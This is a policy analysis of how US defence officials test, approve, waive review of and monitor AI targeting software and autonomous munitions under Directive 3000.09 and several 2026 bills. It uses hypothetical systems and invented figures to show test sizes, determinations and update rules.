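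It is best to report results separately for each condition and approve the weapon only for those where the evidence is good enough. An official might reasonably approve System A for deserts with few civilian radars while the Army continues testing it for coasts.

### Testing staff and software together

A file might contain evidence that 98 per cent of System B's recommendations are correct. That is useful, but because people attack targets based on those recommendations, the official also needs to know what staff do with the other 2 per cent.

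In the earlier example, staff caught nine in ten of System B's 42 wrong recommendations in a week, which left about four wrong attacks. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but staff come to trust the software and catch only half its errors. The 21 wrong recommendations would then lead to ten or eleven wrong attacks, more than twice as many as before the update.

These numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the mechanism. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, either by accepting wrong advice or by missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

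The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Their own experiment, run in May 2025, measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets relied on the advice more appropriately than the public did. They were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken algorithm, according to Defense One (2026).

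This is encouraging evidence about education, though the researchers can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for a survey that took about 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit, whereas staff using System B would work through 300 recommendations a day during a war, perhaps for months.

A larger experiment found that soldiers trusted software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but less so when its recommendations were explained. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) about what appears to be the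 same experiment report no evidence of automation bias but warn that it is only one study.

The experiment does not show that System B is safe with a person in charge. It compared how willing people were to approve strikes on advice from software and from human officers, but did not test how well they detect a wrong recommendation. Explanations that make staff more willing to approve strikes could lead them to accept more good advice, bad advice or both. People may also take more care when they know researchers are watching.

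Evidence from real operations is disputed. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, described operators approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the official should also find out who sets the software's threshold for recommending a target, and how high it is.

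Since the studies disagree, the Department should test the staff who will use System B. Testers could mix known errors into a normal flow of recommendations, at wartime speed, and count how many of the errors staff accept. They should also count the correct recommendations that staff reject. They should then run the same exercise without the software, because staff also make mistakes without it.

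A realistic test of this kind takes several days. If staff catch all of 29 planted errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident that staff miss fewer than 10 per cent of errors. At a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, 29 errors require 1,450 recommendations, or nearly five days' work at 300 a day. Testers could finish in a day by making a tenth of the recommendations wrong, but staff who see that many mistakes will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in a real headquarters.

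### The independent test office

Somebody has to design these trials and report honestly on them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after a series of weapons failed, including the Sergeant York air-defence gun, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

The office is now much smaller. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight.

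The proposed budget would shrink the office further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists a request of $112.4 million for fiscal 2027, down from the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. Money for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons damage targets and survive attacks, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. Congress may provide more.

The same budget would more than double funding for test science and technology, to $3.8 billion. The Pentagon also requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, though most of that depends on separate legislation. It would have better testing equipment and many more autonomous weapons to test, but fewer independent people to judge the results.

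Hegseth ordered the staff cuts in May 2025. He said the office performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The services run most of the tests themselves, so there is a reasonable case for removing duplicated work. GAO's findings concern the risk that problems go undetected, but they include no confirmed case of an undetected problem reaching troops, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

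The cuts, though, affect areas that matter for assessing a munition like System A. Military Times reports that the office's staff described gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving radars. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. If System A used that route, its file might well contain no independent assessment.

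The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would nevertheless give the office more duties. The Coons-Reed bill would apply these duties whether or not a system was already on the oversight list. With 45 posts, the office would probably have to rely on the services' own reports for many systems. Congress will have to fund the staff to write an independent judgment for every file if it wants one.

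### How to recognise a thin file

Suppose the summary for System A includes the sentence "The munition completed 60 engagements with no unintended engagements." This could be true but nearly useless, so the official should find out how many of the 60 flights included a civilian radar, how many included jamming, and whether the Army or an independent tester decided what counted as an error.

The official should also ask whether these were the only 60 flights. A munition with a 5 per cent error rate has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 60 flights without a mistake. If the programme runs five sets of 60 flights, the chance of completing at least one set without a mistake rises to about 21 per cent. Engineers may have good reasons to start again after repairing a fault, but the file should include the failed sets and explain what changed.

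Dates and version numbers can reveal other gaps. If testers flew version 3 of the software, the lawyers reviewed version 2 and the Army plans to field version 4, none of the evidence covers the version troops will receive. Phrases such as "training will be developed" are appropriate in the first file, but in the second they mean that the work is unfinished.

For System B, the clearest warning sign is an accuracy figure with no information about the staff. Another is a list of limitations general enough to fit any software, such as "performance may vary with data quality." A useful entry would give the rate at which the program confuses tractors with rocket launchers in farmland.

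A longer file is not necessarily more useful, because the one result that matters can be hard to find in 900 pages. A one-page table could list each test condition with the software version and the number of trials, wrong attacks and missed targets. As long as staff report the failures they know about, an official who saw that the table showed no trials under jamming would know what to ask for before signing.

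## Writing the determination, notifying Congress and handling urgent cases

Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the approving official must determine "in writing" that the system satisfies the bill's eight requirements. One sentence would be enough, and the official doesn't have to give reasons, publish the document or send it to Congress.

The Department of Defense asks for even less in Directive 3000.09, which requires three officials to approve a weapon and verify a list of items but does not say they must do so in writing, though they presumably sign something. The directive does, however, require programmes to document a conclusion that a weapon is exempt from the review.

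### A bare determination and a reasoned one

Suppose an Under Secretary approves System B in February 2027. These invented lines would comply with S. 4656:

> I have reviewed System B and determine that it satisfies the requirements of subsection (c). I approve it for operational deployment.

A targeting officer who reads this determination can't tell which version of the system it covers, where staff may use the system, or whether the system may recommend targeting people as well as vehicles. An investigator two years later won't be able to find out from it what the Under Secretary knew, or whether the Under Secretary opened the file before signing.

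A more useful document might read:

> 1. I approve version 3.2 of System B to recommend military vehicles and radar sites to trained targeting staff at two headquarters. The approval covers the desert area on the attached map and ends on 28 February 2028.
> 2. I rely on the trial of 9 to 13 November 2026, in which staff received 1,450 recommendations. Of these, 29 were wrong, and staff accepted one of the 29.
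> 3. In farmland the program mistakes about one tractor in eight for a rocket launcher. I do not approve its use there.
> 4. The operational testers wanted another trial, with night shifts, before any deployment. I decided not to wait, but staff may use the program only by day until that trial is complete.
> 5. Each headquarters must plant known errors among the recommendations every week. If staff accept more than one in ten of these errors over four weeks, the commander must stop using the program and tell my office within 24 hours.

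The figures in the second paragraph let a reader check the decision. Staff accepted one of 29 wrong recommendations, or about 3.4 per cent. In the running example, System B makes 42 wrong recommendations a week, so one or two would lead to attacks. But 29 is a small sample, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 15 per cent, which would mean up to about six wrong attacks a week. An official who writes these numbers down has to decide whether six is tolerable, a decision the bare version lets the official avoid.

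Stating the approved missions and places matters because later decisions depend on them. Under the directive, an earlier approval covers a modified weapon only if the changes keep it within the scope officials approved. The directive lists the changes that count: algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If the approval mentions none of these, a programme manager can argue that almost any change is within its scope. Even the longer example omits countermeasures. A real document would need a line on decoys, such as inflatable launchers.

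For a weapon like System A, the approved places should include any territory it passes through. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He wrote that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after an accident there, and that an adversary might provoke one for that reason. The approving officials could require the host government's consent before a unit stores or launches System A in that country.

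The determination should record any known failure and what the official decided to do about it. The tractor figure is useful because it justifies a ban on using System B on farmland, but an enemy who knew it could hide launchers among tractors. The exact rates can go in a classified annex, as long as the units using System B can read which uses the official has ruled out.

Officials will most want to leave out dissent. The testers and AI specialists on the working group can object to a weapon but not block it, and neither the directive nor S. 4656 requires anyone to record what they said. If the record shows that testers wanted a night trial and the official went ahead without one, an investigator knows that the official was aware of the risk. But people who expect Congress to read their objections may object to everything to protect themselves, or put nothing in writing. Recording only an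 office's formal objection, with the official's answer beside it, would limit both problems.

The longer version is about 150 words, so it need not take much time to write, and an official who can't complete it probably lacks the evidence to approve. Copying from earlier determinations is a greater risk. By the twentieth, staff will have a template, and every list of known failures may look the same. Lawyers may also advise officials to write less, since a critic could quote any sentence after an accident. That is a good reason for Congress or the Department to prescribe the contents instead of leaving them to each official.

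### The notices to Congress

S. 4656 requires the Secretary to tell Congress more than the approving official has to write. At least 15 days before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence application, the Secretary must notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. The notice must contain:

- a description of the application
- its missions, its operating environment and, where relevant, its targets or the decisions it supports
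- a summary of the testing
- the main safeguards, limitations and fallback procedures
- the accountable human decision-makers and the operators
- anything else the Secretary considers appropriate

Most of this would also appear in a reasoned determination. If the official has signed a determination without reasons, staff will have to write the explanation for Congress afterwards, and the official may never have agreed with it. Attaching a reasoned determination to the notice would avoid this problem and add almost no work.

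The notice does not have to summarise the legal review or mention dissent. It might not name the approving official either, because the phrase "accountable human decision-makers" seems to mean the people in charge of using the system.

A separate rule covers autonomous weapons that the bill exempts from its ban, such as the ship's defensive gun. At least 30 days before fielding one, the Secretary must send a written certification to the congressional defence committees, including those that control funding. It must state which exception applies and summarise the legal review and the tests. It must also describe the weapon's mission and class of target, its limits of time, place and environment, and how operators can step in and stop it. If the Secretary has certified the weapon before, the new certification must list any substantial changes.

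Suppose the bill were in force and the Department wanted to field the gun and begin using both systems on 1 March 2027. The notice for System B would be due by Sunday 14 February and the certification for the gun by Saturday 30 January, so a careful office would send each on the Friday before. The gun is a high-consequence application, so if it were the first of its category to be deployed, it would also need the 15-day notice, by 14 February.

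The certification deadline depends on the date of fielding, which may be well before the date of use. If the Navy made the gun available to a ship on 1 February for a mission in March, the certification would be due on 2 January.

These dates are only an illustration. The bill gives the Secretary 180 days after enactment to set up the process for designating categories. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January.

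A second system in a category that Congress already knows about appears to need no new notice. Suppose the notice for System B describes software that finds vehicles in a desert, and in June the Department deploys another program that recommends individual people in a city as targets. Both support lethal targeting, so the second program would need a senior official's signature, but Congress might not hear of it in advance. The Department could even argue that System B itself needs no notice, because US forces already use the Maven Smart System and so first deployed a system in this category long ago.

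The wording is ambiguous because the deadline refers to a category, while the list of contents refers to "the application". Replacing "a category of" with "each" would remove the ambiguity. The rule for excepted weapons already requires a certification for each system.

That rule allows a weapon to be "developed, procured, fielded, or employed" only if the Secretary certifies, among other things, that it has completed realistic testing. Read literally, the rule would bar the Navy from developing a new gun until it had tested the finished gun. The drafters probably meant the testing condition to apply only from fielding onwards, and they should write that into the rule.

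The committees have 15 days to get a briefing and ask some questions, but they cannot block the deployment and may not use the time at all.

### Waiving the directive's review

The Deputy Secretary may waive the directive's senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman, may request a waiver. The Army or a commander who needs the weapon must get one of these four officials to agree to request it.

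The directive doesn't define urgent military need or bar waivers for weapons that officials have already turned down. If the Under Secretary for Policy refused System A, the acquisition chief could ask for a waiver the next day. The waiver would then work as an appeal, decided by one person who doesn't have to hear from the official who refused.

A waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the two approvals. System A's designers must still allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The Army must still test the munition realistically, arrange a legal review and certify that it has trained the operators. Commanders must still use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war.

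But no senior official would check that the Army had done any of this. The waiver also removes the directive's explicit check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, such as the airport's radar. The General Counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons that go to the senior officials, but would probably not do so here, which would leave the review to the Army's own lawyers.

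A less obvious effect of skipping the senior review is that the directive then sets no clear deadline for finishing tests. The directive requires testing for every autonomous weapon, but only the senior review makes officials verify the results before fielding. Other purchasing rules may set a deadline. If they don't, the Army could send System A to war in March, complete the trials in September and argue that it had complied.

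In an assessment of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch called the waiver one of several significant loopholes carried over from 2012. It asked the Department to limit waivers and make its weapon reviews transparent. When asked at a briefing for campaigners in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. Waivers are at least as hard for outsiders to trace as these reviews.

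Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act now requires the Department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the Department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, but may include a classified annex.

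If the Deputy Secretary waived the review of System A on 1 March 2027, Congress would have to be notified by 31 March. A brigade launching 20 munitions a week would have used about 86 by then. If one attack in 200 were wrong, there would be a 35 per cent chance that at least one wrong attack had happened by that date.

The expected duration is only an estimate, and the waiver doesn't end when that time runs out. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring the Department to tell Congress when it extends a waiver past the stated period, and to report regularly on any waiver with no end date. They point out that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. A temporary exception could then become permanent without Congress noticing.

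The Senate committee's defence bill would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review. Officials generally can't waive a legal requirement unless the law allows it, so if Congress enacted the review without the waiver, the Deputy Secretary might lose that power, leaving no lawful shortcut for urgent cases. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December, settles the point. If it doesn't, Congress should settle it in a later act.

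The other document is the updated directive that the White House ordered in June. Gallego worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force. Either change would do more harm than an occasional waiver, because the current waiver still requires officials to test the system. Extending the waiver to the testing section would remove most of the protection civilians still have when officials skip the review.

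### The exceptions in the 2026 bills

S. 4656 has no waiver of senior approval, and its emergency exception applies only to the 15-day notice. If the Secretary determines that "extraordinary circumstances" affect national security, the notice may arrive up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of those circumstances. Even then, a senior official must have approved System B in writing before anyone uses it on a real mission.

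Suppose staff start using System B at 6 a.m. on 1 March. The notice is due by 6 a.m. on 3 March. At 300 recommendations a day, the program will have made 600 by then, of which 12 are wrong. If staff accept one error in 29, as in the example determination, there is about a 34 per cent chance they will have accepted at least one of the 12. This two-day delay is short compared with the 30 days allowed under the fiscal 2026 act, but the pace can be faster in a war. US forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*.

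The 30-day certification has no emergency exception. If a new kind of missile threatened the fleet, the Navy could not field a new defensive gun until at least 30 days after the Secretary certified it, but it could start using targeting software the day an official signed. The gun should have the shorter wait, because it shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision and a delay could lead to the loss of the ship. The drafters could let the Secretary certify such a weapon on the day it is fielded, if the tests and legal review are complete.

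Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced on 17 March 2026, has a broader exception. According to Responsible Statecraft, it would ban killing with autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary could waive that limit in extraordinary circumstances. According to Congress.wiki's summary of the bill, the Secretary would have to issue the waiver in writing and could not delegate the decision. A waiver could last up to a year, and the Secretary could renew it. Congress would get an unclassified five-day notice, which could have a classified annex.

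For some of these waivers, the Department would also have to show that the AI makes errors no more often than people do, according to documented human error rates. This is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose records show that aircrews attack the wrong radar 2 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that System A does no worse, testers would need 149 trials without an error. If the records show that tired crews under fire are wrong 10 per cent of the time, testers would need only 29 error-free trials, so a worse human record makes the waiver easier to get. Congress.wiki raises a similar concern about baselines that are high or poorly defined. For many tasks, nobody has kept a record of human errors.

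| Exception | What it sets aside | Who decides | How long it lasts | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Senior review, before development and before fielding | Deputy Secretary | No limit stated | Notice within 30 days, with reasons and expected duration |
| AI Guardrails Act waiver | The limit on autonomous killing | Secretary, in person | Up to a year, renewable | Five-day notice |
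| S. 4656, late notice | The 15-day wait, but not the approval | Secretary | 48 hours from deployment | The usual notice and a statement of the circumstances |
| S. 4656, certification of excepted weapons | Nothing, because there is no emergency exception | Nobody | Not applicable | Certification 30 days before fielding |

### Whether the exceptions empty the rules

Responsible Statecraft asked several specialists about the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills. The most sceptical was Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University and author of a book on automated warfare. He asked what a law would achieve if it let an Under Secretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and strong supporter of military AI, approve the technology's riskiest uses. He also called the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole that would probably make the law meaningless.

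Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association disagreed. He called the exceptions in both bills "very strict" because they apply only in extraordinary circumstances and require senior officials to give a credible explanation. But he conceded that the Department will always find a way around Congress if it is determined to.

John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, took a position between them. He wrote that national security bills often contain waivers, but that for AI that could kill civilians with little human involvement, Congress should have to vote for a system before anyone uses it. He thought a waiver that requires only a finding and a report gives the executive too much freedom.

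González's point about Michael is about who signs. Tightening every exception in S. 4656 would not address it, because an Under Secretary who favours a system can approve it through the ordinary process. González is only partly right about nuclear weapons. No official could override the bill's ban on AI target selection and launch, though one might approve other uses in nuclear command and control.

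His point about the word "appropriate" is stronger. If the Department decides for itself how much human judgment is appropriate, it may never need Slotkin's waiver. An office that wanted System A would argue that the launch order supplied enough judgment, and would proceed without a waiver. The Department would then make no finding of extraordinary circumstances and would not notify Congress. The directive uses the same standard, but it also requires named officials to verify that a weapon meets it.

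Klare's description fits S. 4656 better than Slotkin's bill. Under S. 4656, an emergency delays a notice by at most 17 days, from 15 days before deployment to two days after, whereas under Slotkin's bill it could remove the limit itself for a year at a time. Under both bills, the Secretary has to give an explanation, but nobody has the job of deciding whether it is credible.

Chappell's preference for a congressional vote is realistic for a rare weapon such as System A, and S. 4656 would require such a vote. Requiring a vote on every targeting program would overwhelm Congress or stop the programs. For software and for the directive's waiver, the practical question is therefore how to limit exceptions that Congress doesn't vote on.

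### Limiting the exceptions

An expiry date is the most valuable limit because it doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Unlike an open-ended waiver, one that lasts 90 days ends unless somebody acts to renew it. The administration has accepted this principle elsewhere. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Waivers of that rule last at most a year, and agencies must report them to the President's science and national security advisers, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). There seems to be little reason to require an expiry date for a waiver that keeps a supplier but not for one that allows an autonomous weapon to be fielded.

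If a war outlasts the 90-day waiver, troops could lose a weapon they have come to depend on. But everyone would know the expiry date in advance, and the ordinary review could start on the day the waiver is granted. If that review takes three months, it would finish at about the time the waiver ended.

Unrestricted renewal would undo most of this. A one-year waiver renewed four times lasts five years, and by then the emergency has become normal. Renewal should be harder to get than the original waiver, because by then there is evidence from real use. For System A, the Army could be required to report how many munitions it launched, what they hit and which tests it has finished. If it has finished none, the Deputy Secretary should refuse to renew the waiver.

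Written reasons help only if somebody can check them. "An urgent operational need exists" could be written about any request. It would be better to write that enemy radars have helped shoot down three aircraft since 4 February, that the missiles in stock can't reach those radars, and that a full review would end in June. Each of these claims can be checked, and if the missiles can reach the radars, the case for the waiver fails. Section 1061 requires a rationale but sets no standard for how specific it must be.

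Publishing data on waivers would let people outside the committees notice patterns. The committees may keep even an unclassified notice to themselves. Details of System A's radar library have to stay secret, but the Department could publish how many waivers it granted each year, how many it renewed and how long each lasted. A rise from one waiver a year to 15 would suggest that the ordinary review was too slow or that officials had stopped using it.

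Requiring the Secretary's personal decision, as Slotkin's bill would, makes waivers more awkward to request and makes clear who granted them. But it is a weak restraint on a Secretary who wants the weapon and has little time to read the file. The Secretary's signature would do more good at renewal, when there is more evidence and the decision is less hurried.

In many urgent cases, officials could avoid a waiver by approving a narrower use. Suppose System A has completed 299 desert trials without an error, the coastal trials have barely begun, and aircrews are dying over a desert. The three officials could approve the munition for that desert for 60 days and refuse to approve it for the coast. They would be relying on evidence they have, and their approval would set limits that the directive doesn't require in a waiver.

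S. 4656 doesn't let officials waive its approval requirement, but a hurried official might instead use the phrase "as appropriate to the application" to excuse missing tests. The determination should therefore state which tests the Department has not done, why the official is not waiting for them, and when they must be finished.

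## Keeping the approval valid after deployment

An approval rests on tests of one version of a system in one setting. Suppose three officials approve System A on 1 March 2027 to attack air-defence radars over a desert. By autumn, engineers may have retrained its software, or the Army may have added a new type of radar to its target library. Commanders may want System A to escort bombers, or the fighting may have moved to a coast. The enemy may have learned to switch its radars off after ten seconds. Any of these changes could make the test report a poor guide to what System A will do, even though the approval is still in force. A change in enemy tactics is the hardest to notice because it requires no action by the Department.

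### What the directive requires after a change

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon that falls outside the scope of its old approval must go through both senior reviews again. The Department of Defense limits this to weapons that "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, but doesn't define "substantially".

If the Army moves unmodified munitions from the desert to the coast, a programme manager could argue there is no new version to review. Commanders must still use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, which should rule out the coast if officials approved the munitions only for the desert. If the enemy changes tactics but the munition stays the same, the directive may require more testing but doesn't clearly require a new signature.

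Changes that don't need a new signature can still need tests. After initial operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs how programmes test later changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states. System A might have three: searching, tracking and attacking. If an update lets it break off an attack and circle while it listens again, testers must examine that behaviour and may have to repeat operational tests of the whole weapon. The service must also arrange a legal review of the modification.

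The directive requires programmes to document exemptions, but does not require them to document a decision that an old approval still covers a modified weapon. It also has no procedure for withdrawing an approval.

### Continuing duties under S. 4656

The U.S. Senate text of Senator Gillibrand's bill includes logs and continuous monitoring among its eight requirements, but it doesn't specify who reads the monitoring data or what result should stop the system. It also doesn't specify whether an updated system needs a new determination, so an office could treat System B as the same application through a dozen versions.

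The bill is clearer about who can stop a system. For each approved application, the Secretary must identify an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, with authority that matches the risk. They must be trained in how the system fails and, where technically feasible, have access to the information behind its important outputs. They must have the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or shut down the system. A commander can order staff to close System B at once, but if System A flies beyond radio range, the commander can only cancel the next launch.

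The certification for excepted weapons, such as the ship's defensive gun, may not cover some updates. The Secretary must list substantial modifications when certifying a weapon before fielding, but the bill doesn't say that a software update counts as fielding. If the Navy updated the gun at sea, it could argue that the bill required no new certification to Congress.

Any authorisation that Congress gives System A is limited to three years from the date the resolution becomes law. If a munition needed another 18 months of testing, half of that period would pass before its first launch. To renew the authorisation, the Secretary must certify past compliance but doesn't have to supply test results, so a munition on its tenth software version could qualify on the record of the previous nine.

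The bill would also require reports from companies that supply frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as important to national security. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tampering with training data or updates. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour that they had not already disclosed. These reports could reveal that System B contains a compromised model. An ordinary update is not in itself a reportable incident, though it could change System B's recommendations just as much.

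### Monitoring and incident records

Counting wrong attacks is a slow way to monitor System A. A brigade launching 20 munitions a week makes 80 attacks in four weeks. If new enemy decoys raise the error rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent, there is still about a 20 per cent chance that the 80 attacks include no errors. Staff also may not know what each munition hit, and the explosion destroys any log on board.

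It would be better for the munition to transmit, before impact, which signal it recognised and how closely that signal matched its library. Staff could then notice a rise in weak matches before one led a munition to strike an airport. Jamming would block some transmissions, so staff should also track how many never arrive.

System B produces evidence much faster. It makes 2,100 recommendations a week, so a rise in its error rate from 2 to 4 per cent adds 42 wrong ones each week. But somebody has to find out which ones were wrong, and a headquarters busy with the next day's targets may not check.

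The Senate committee's proposed repository would record unintended behaviour, failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. A near miss might be a munition that turns towards an airport's radar and then breaks off. One brigade could dismiss that as a fluke, but five similar reports from different brigades would be a reason to stop launches near airports.

The May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a more detailed proposal. It would protect people who report incidents in good faith, and a designated official would decide whether each incident needed a local, programme-level or Department-wide response. For a Department-wide response, the Department would have to confirm that it had made any planned fixes before operational use continued. For a programme-level response,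 retesting and limits on use would be optional.

The House text doesn't require anyone to send incident reports to the officials who approved the system. Congress could require that those officials receive every report of a serious incident and then confirm, narrow or suspend their approval within 14 days. It is unconfirmed whether either chamber's incident provisions are in the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December.

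### A new recognition model for System A

Suppose that by September 2027, six months after the approval, the enemy has changed its radars and System A misses a third of them. Engineers retrain its target-recognition model on new recordings. The new version finds nearly all the radars, and the brigade wants it right away.

The contractor and the programme office know about the change first. The Army, which owns the weapon, must monitor it for changes that require more tests, and coordinates this with the research chief and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The brigade has to know which version is on each munition, because old and new stock may be in the same depot.

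A Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since 8 September 2026, should make such changes easier to trace. It requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The Department's organisations must also check an AI system's performance before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. Retraining can change which radars System A attacks without changing a line of code, so reading the code would not reveal much about its update.

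The Army should then repeat the parts of the original evidence that the new model could affect:

- **Recognition:** Testers replay the signals recorded in the original trials through both versions and examine every case where the two disagree.
- **Flight:** They fly the new version against altered radars, civilian radars and decoys, with and without jamming.
- **Limits:** They check that the munition still stays inside its search area and breaks off when it should.
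- **Crews:** Trainers explain any change in when the munition attacks or what operators see.
- **Law:** Lawyers review the modification using the new test results.

Testers should compare the kinds of errors the old and new versions make, as well as the number. Suppose the old version makes two wrong attacks in 400, both on derelict radars in empty desert, and the new version makes one in 400, on an airport. The error rate has halved, but the officials who approved the old version never agreed to risk hitting an airport.

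Whether the March approval still covers the munition depends on what the officials wrote. If they approved only version 3, the Army needs a new approval for version 4. If they approved "System A" without specifying a version, the Army can argue that a better recognition model is not a substantial change. The directive doesn't name anyone to settle the question. In practice the Army would decide first, because it submits its own weapons for review and doesn't have to consult the working group.

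The Army has a strong reason to decide that the old approval still applies, because the directive allows only two full senior reviews or none, and aircrews are facing radars that the old version misses. A sensible middle course would be for the working group to compare the two sets of test results and give a written answer within ten working days. It would send the update to the three officials if testers had found a new kind of error or if the Army wanted to use the munition somewhere new. In the meantime, the brigade could keep using version 3, provided the altered radars had made it less effective but no more likely to hit the wrong target.

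### Approving versions, ranges or periods

Officials could avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance what ends an approval.

| Rule | What ends the approval | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every version | Any software change | The evidence always matches the software in use | Fixes wait for a signature |
| Approve a range of change | A change outside stated limits | Routine updates reach troops quickly | Somebody must judge the limits, and small changes add up |
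| Approve for a fixed time | A date | Nobody has to notice a change | The system may change greatly before that date |

Requiring officials to approve every version would overwhelm them. If 40 systems each received six updates a year and each file took 15 hours to review, one official would need 3,600 hours a year, more than the 2,500-hour working year assumed earlier. Troops would also have to wait for fixes for known faults, so the rule could make some systems less safe.

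The directive in effect approves a range, which works only if the officials define that range. They also need to compare each update with the version they approved, because comparing it only with the previous update allows performance to drift. If each of six updates may add half a percentage point to the error rate, the last could have an error rate three points higher than the approved version.

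In the U.S. Senate draft of a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, a verification lasts three years, after which a fielded system must go through review again as if it had never been deployed. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system also counts as verified, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. If a system were updated every two months, 18 versions could rely on one verification. The bill requires testing of later changes and a monitoring regime, but no senior official would have to look at the results until the three years were up.

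Approving a range of changes, with a short expiry date, would work better than any of these rules alone. The officials could let the Army retrain System A to recognise the same types of radar in the same desert, as long as tests found no new kind of wrong attack and no higher error rate than the approved version's. A new type of target or a new region would need their approval. The whole approval would expire after 12 months, which would force a review even if everyone had overlooked a change in enemy tactics.

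### Thirty days for a new model

Commercial AI models now change faster than most approval processes can follow. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. The House Armed Services Committee text would write the same goal into law through an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework.

The framework would apply only to "enterprise AI platforms", centrally managed services that many parts of the Department share. It would not cover software built for a single weapon or mission, which excludes System A, and also System B if the Army ran it as a separate program. But System B might send queries to a commercial model hosted on one of these platforms. If the platform's operators replaced that model, System B could start making different recommendations even though its own code and screens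 had not changed.

The House proposal includes security tests and a registry of each model's versions and performance. It would let the Department reuse paperwork from earlier authorisations and would leave existing testing requirements in force. A new model could pass a security test showing that outsiders can't easily steal data through it and still confuse tractors with rocket launchers.

Thirty days is enough time to find out, if the Department prepares. The trial of staff and software described earlier needed 1,450 recommendations, or nearly five days at wartime speed. A three-month senior review would be a bigger obstacle, because with a new model every two months, System B would always be at least one model behind.

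Staying one model behind the latest is usually acceptable. The Department could keep System B on the approved model until staff had repeated the trial with the new one. The contract for System B would have to require the supplier to keep the old model running, because otherwise the supplier could force the change by retiring it. The registry could also list every program that depends on each model, so that System B's owners would get a warning before their model was replaced.

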